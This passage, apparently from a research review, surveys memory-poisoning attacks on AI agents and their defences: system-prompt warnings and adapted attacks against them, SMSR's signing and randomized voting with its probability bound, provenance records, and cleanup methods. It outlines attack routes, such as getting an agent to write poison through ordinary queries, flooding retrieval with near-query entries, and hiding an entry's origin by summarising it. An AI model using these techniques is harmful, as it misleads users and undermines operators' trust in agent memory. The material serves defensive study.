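Warnings in the system prompt protected some models better than others. The best-optimised warning cut the share of false preferences that Kimi-K2.6 stored from 95% to 6%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it back to 65%. The same warning stayed effective against adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

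Demonstrations may be easier to store than these false memories. The assistants had to decide that something was worth remembering, whereas EHRAgent, for example, saves every task automatically.

### SMSR's guarantee

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, combines two defences. The first attaches a cryptographic signature to every entry that the system writes through its normal route, and ignores entries without a valid one. This cut the success rate of attacks that insert entries directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. It does nothing against an attacker who plants entries through the agent, because the system signs those too.

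The second defence limits the influence of signed poison. The system retrieves 20 candidates, draws five at random and generates an answer from them, and does this five times. A language model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. If t of the 20 candidates are poisoned, the chance c that a draw contains at least one of them, and the resulting limit on a malicious majority, are

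$$c = 1 - \binom{20-t}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5}, \qquad P(\text{malicious majority}) \le \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, c^{\,i} (1-c)^{5-i}$$

The limit assumes the worst case, in which every draw with a poisoned entry produces a malicious answer.

| Poisoned candidates | Draws containing poison | Limit on malicious majority | Candidates needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 21 |
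| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | 57 |

The guarantee is therefore useful against one poisoned entry but weak against three. In Sharma's 450 trials with one poisoned entry among 20 candidates, 8.0% of final answers were judged malicious (the attack success rate, or ASR). In a separate test, an attacker used only ordinary queries to make the agent write the poison itself, and the defence cut ASR from 65.3% to 5.3%.

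The limit depends on how many poisoned entries reach the 20 candidates. An attacker can increase that number by writing more entries close to the query. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates. Retrieving more candidates would also help, but only if the memory holds enough genuine entries that are still relevant.

The proof doesn't cover tied votes, such as two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither. The judge is a bigger problem, because each test scenario came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, and an operator would have neither. If a judge could recognise malicious answers without them, it could reject those answers directly and the vote would be unnecessary.

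Sharma reports that the full defence lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. This is weak evidence because the study ran 80 such tests over four set-ups, so if it divided them evenly, the difference is a single question. The increase in computation is clearer, from one model call per query to ten.

Random draws also leave out genuine entries. If only one of the 20 candidates contains the answer, that candidate too appears in just a quarter of the draws. This could easily happen with company policies, which Sharma's tests used. It might be less of a problem for demonstrations, because many different records can show the same task.

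A simpler defence did at least as well in the same tests. It compares an answer based on memory with one from the model alone, and uses the model's own answer if they disagree. The attack success rate was 3.8% with this defence, but it offers no guarantee, and using the model's own answer loses whatever the model could learn only from memory.

### Recording where entries came from

*The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that similarity-based retrieval does not check whether a memory is trustworthy. Provenance records address this by storing each memory's origin with it.

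Srivastava and He propose signing only tasks that the agent has carried out and that have passed a check. This would exclude MemoryGraft's records, provided the attacker's code could not call the signing service. It would not exclude MINJA's, because the agent did carry out those tasks. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that a signature proves which component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. A hijacked plugin with permission to write can therefore produce poisoned entries with valid signatures.

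A fuller record would help an operator trace such entries. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a record that links each memory to the user's original request, the planning step and the tool call that produced it, and that includes an expiry date.

The record of an entry's origin must also survive rewriting. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes research showing that an agent can hide the origin of untrusted text by summarising it, since the summary appears to be the agent's own. The proposed remedy ties an entry's authority to its first source, however often the system rewrites it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) similarly gives each entry the lower of its source and content trust scores, and passes low trust on to anything derived from that entry.

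Under such a rule, MINJA's records would count as the attacker's words instead of the agent's. That helps only if the system trusts some users more than others. In a shared memory, most useful records also come from strangers, so distrusting all strangers would remove much of the reason for sharing.

How retrieval uses provenance also matters. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) filled 1.2% of a memory with plainly worded false statements, which removed two-thirds of the memory's value. A content filter rejected none of 360 poisoned entries, and adding a provenance score to the similarity score worked no better than no defence. When the scores are added, a small provenance bonus can't offset a close match, while a large one ranks irrelevant trusted entries above relevant untrusted ones.

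The paper suggests limiting how many untrusted entries can appear in the prompt, but does not implement or test this. Like selection by cluster, this limit would keep near-copies from filling the prompt, although a single close match could still change an answer.

Provenance also helps with cleaning up after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways to clean a memory containing 30 poisoned entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale that combines removing poison, keeping useful entries and preventing the poison's return. This method failed on malicious instructions embedded in otherwise genuine memories from trusted sources. No automatic method could remove those instructions without destroying the genuine information, so *memorywire* sets these memories aside for a person to review.
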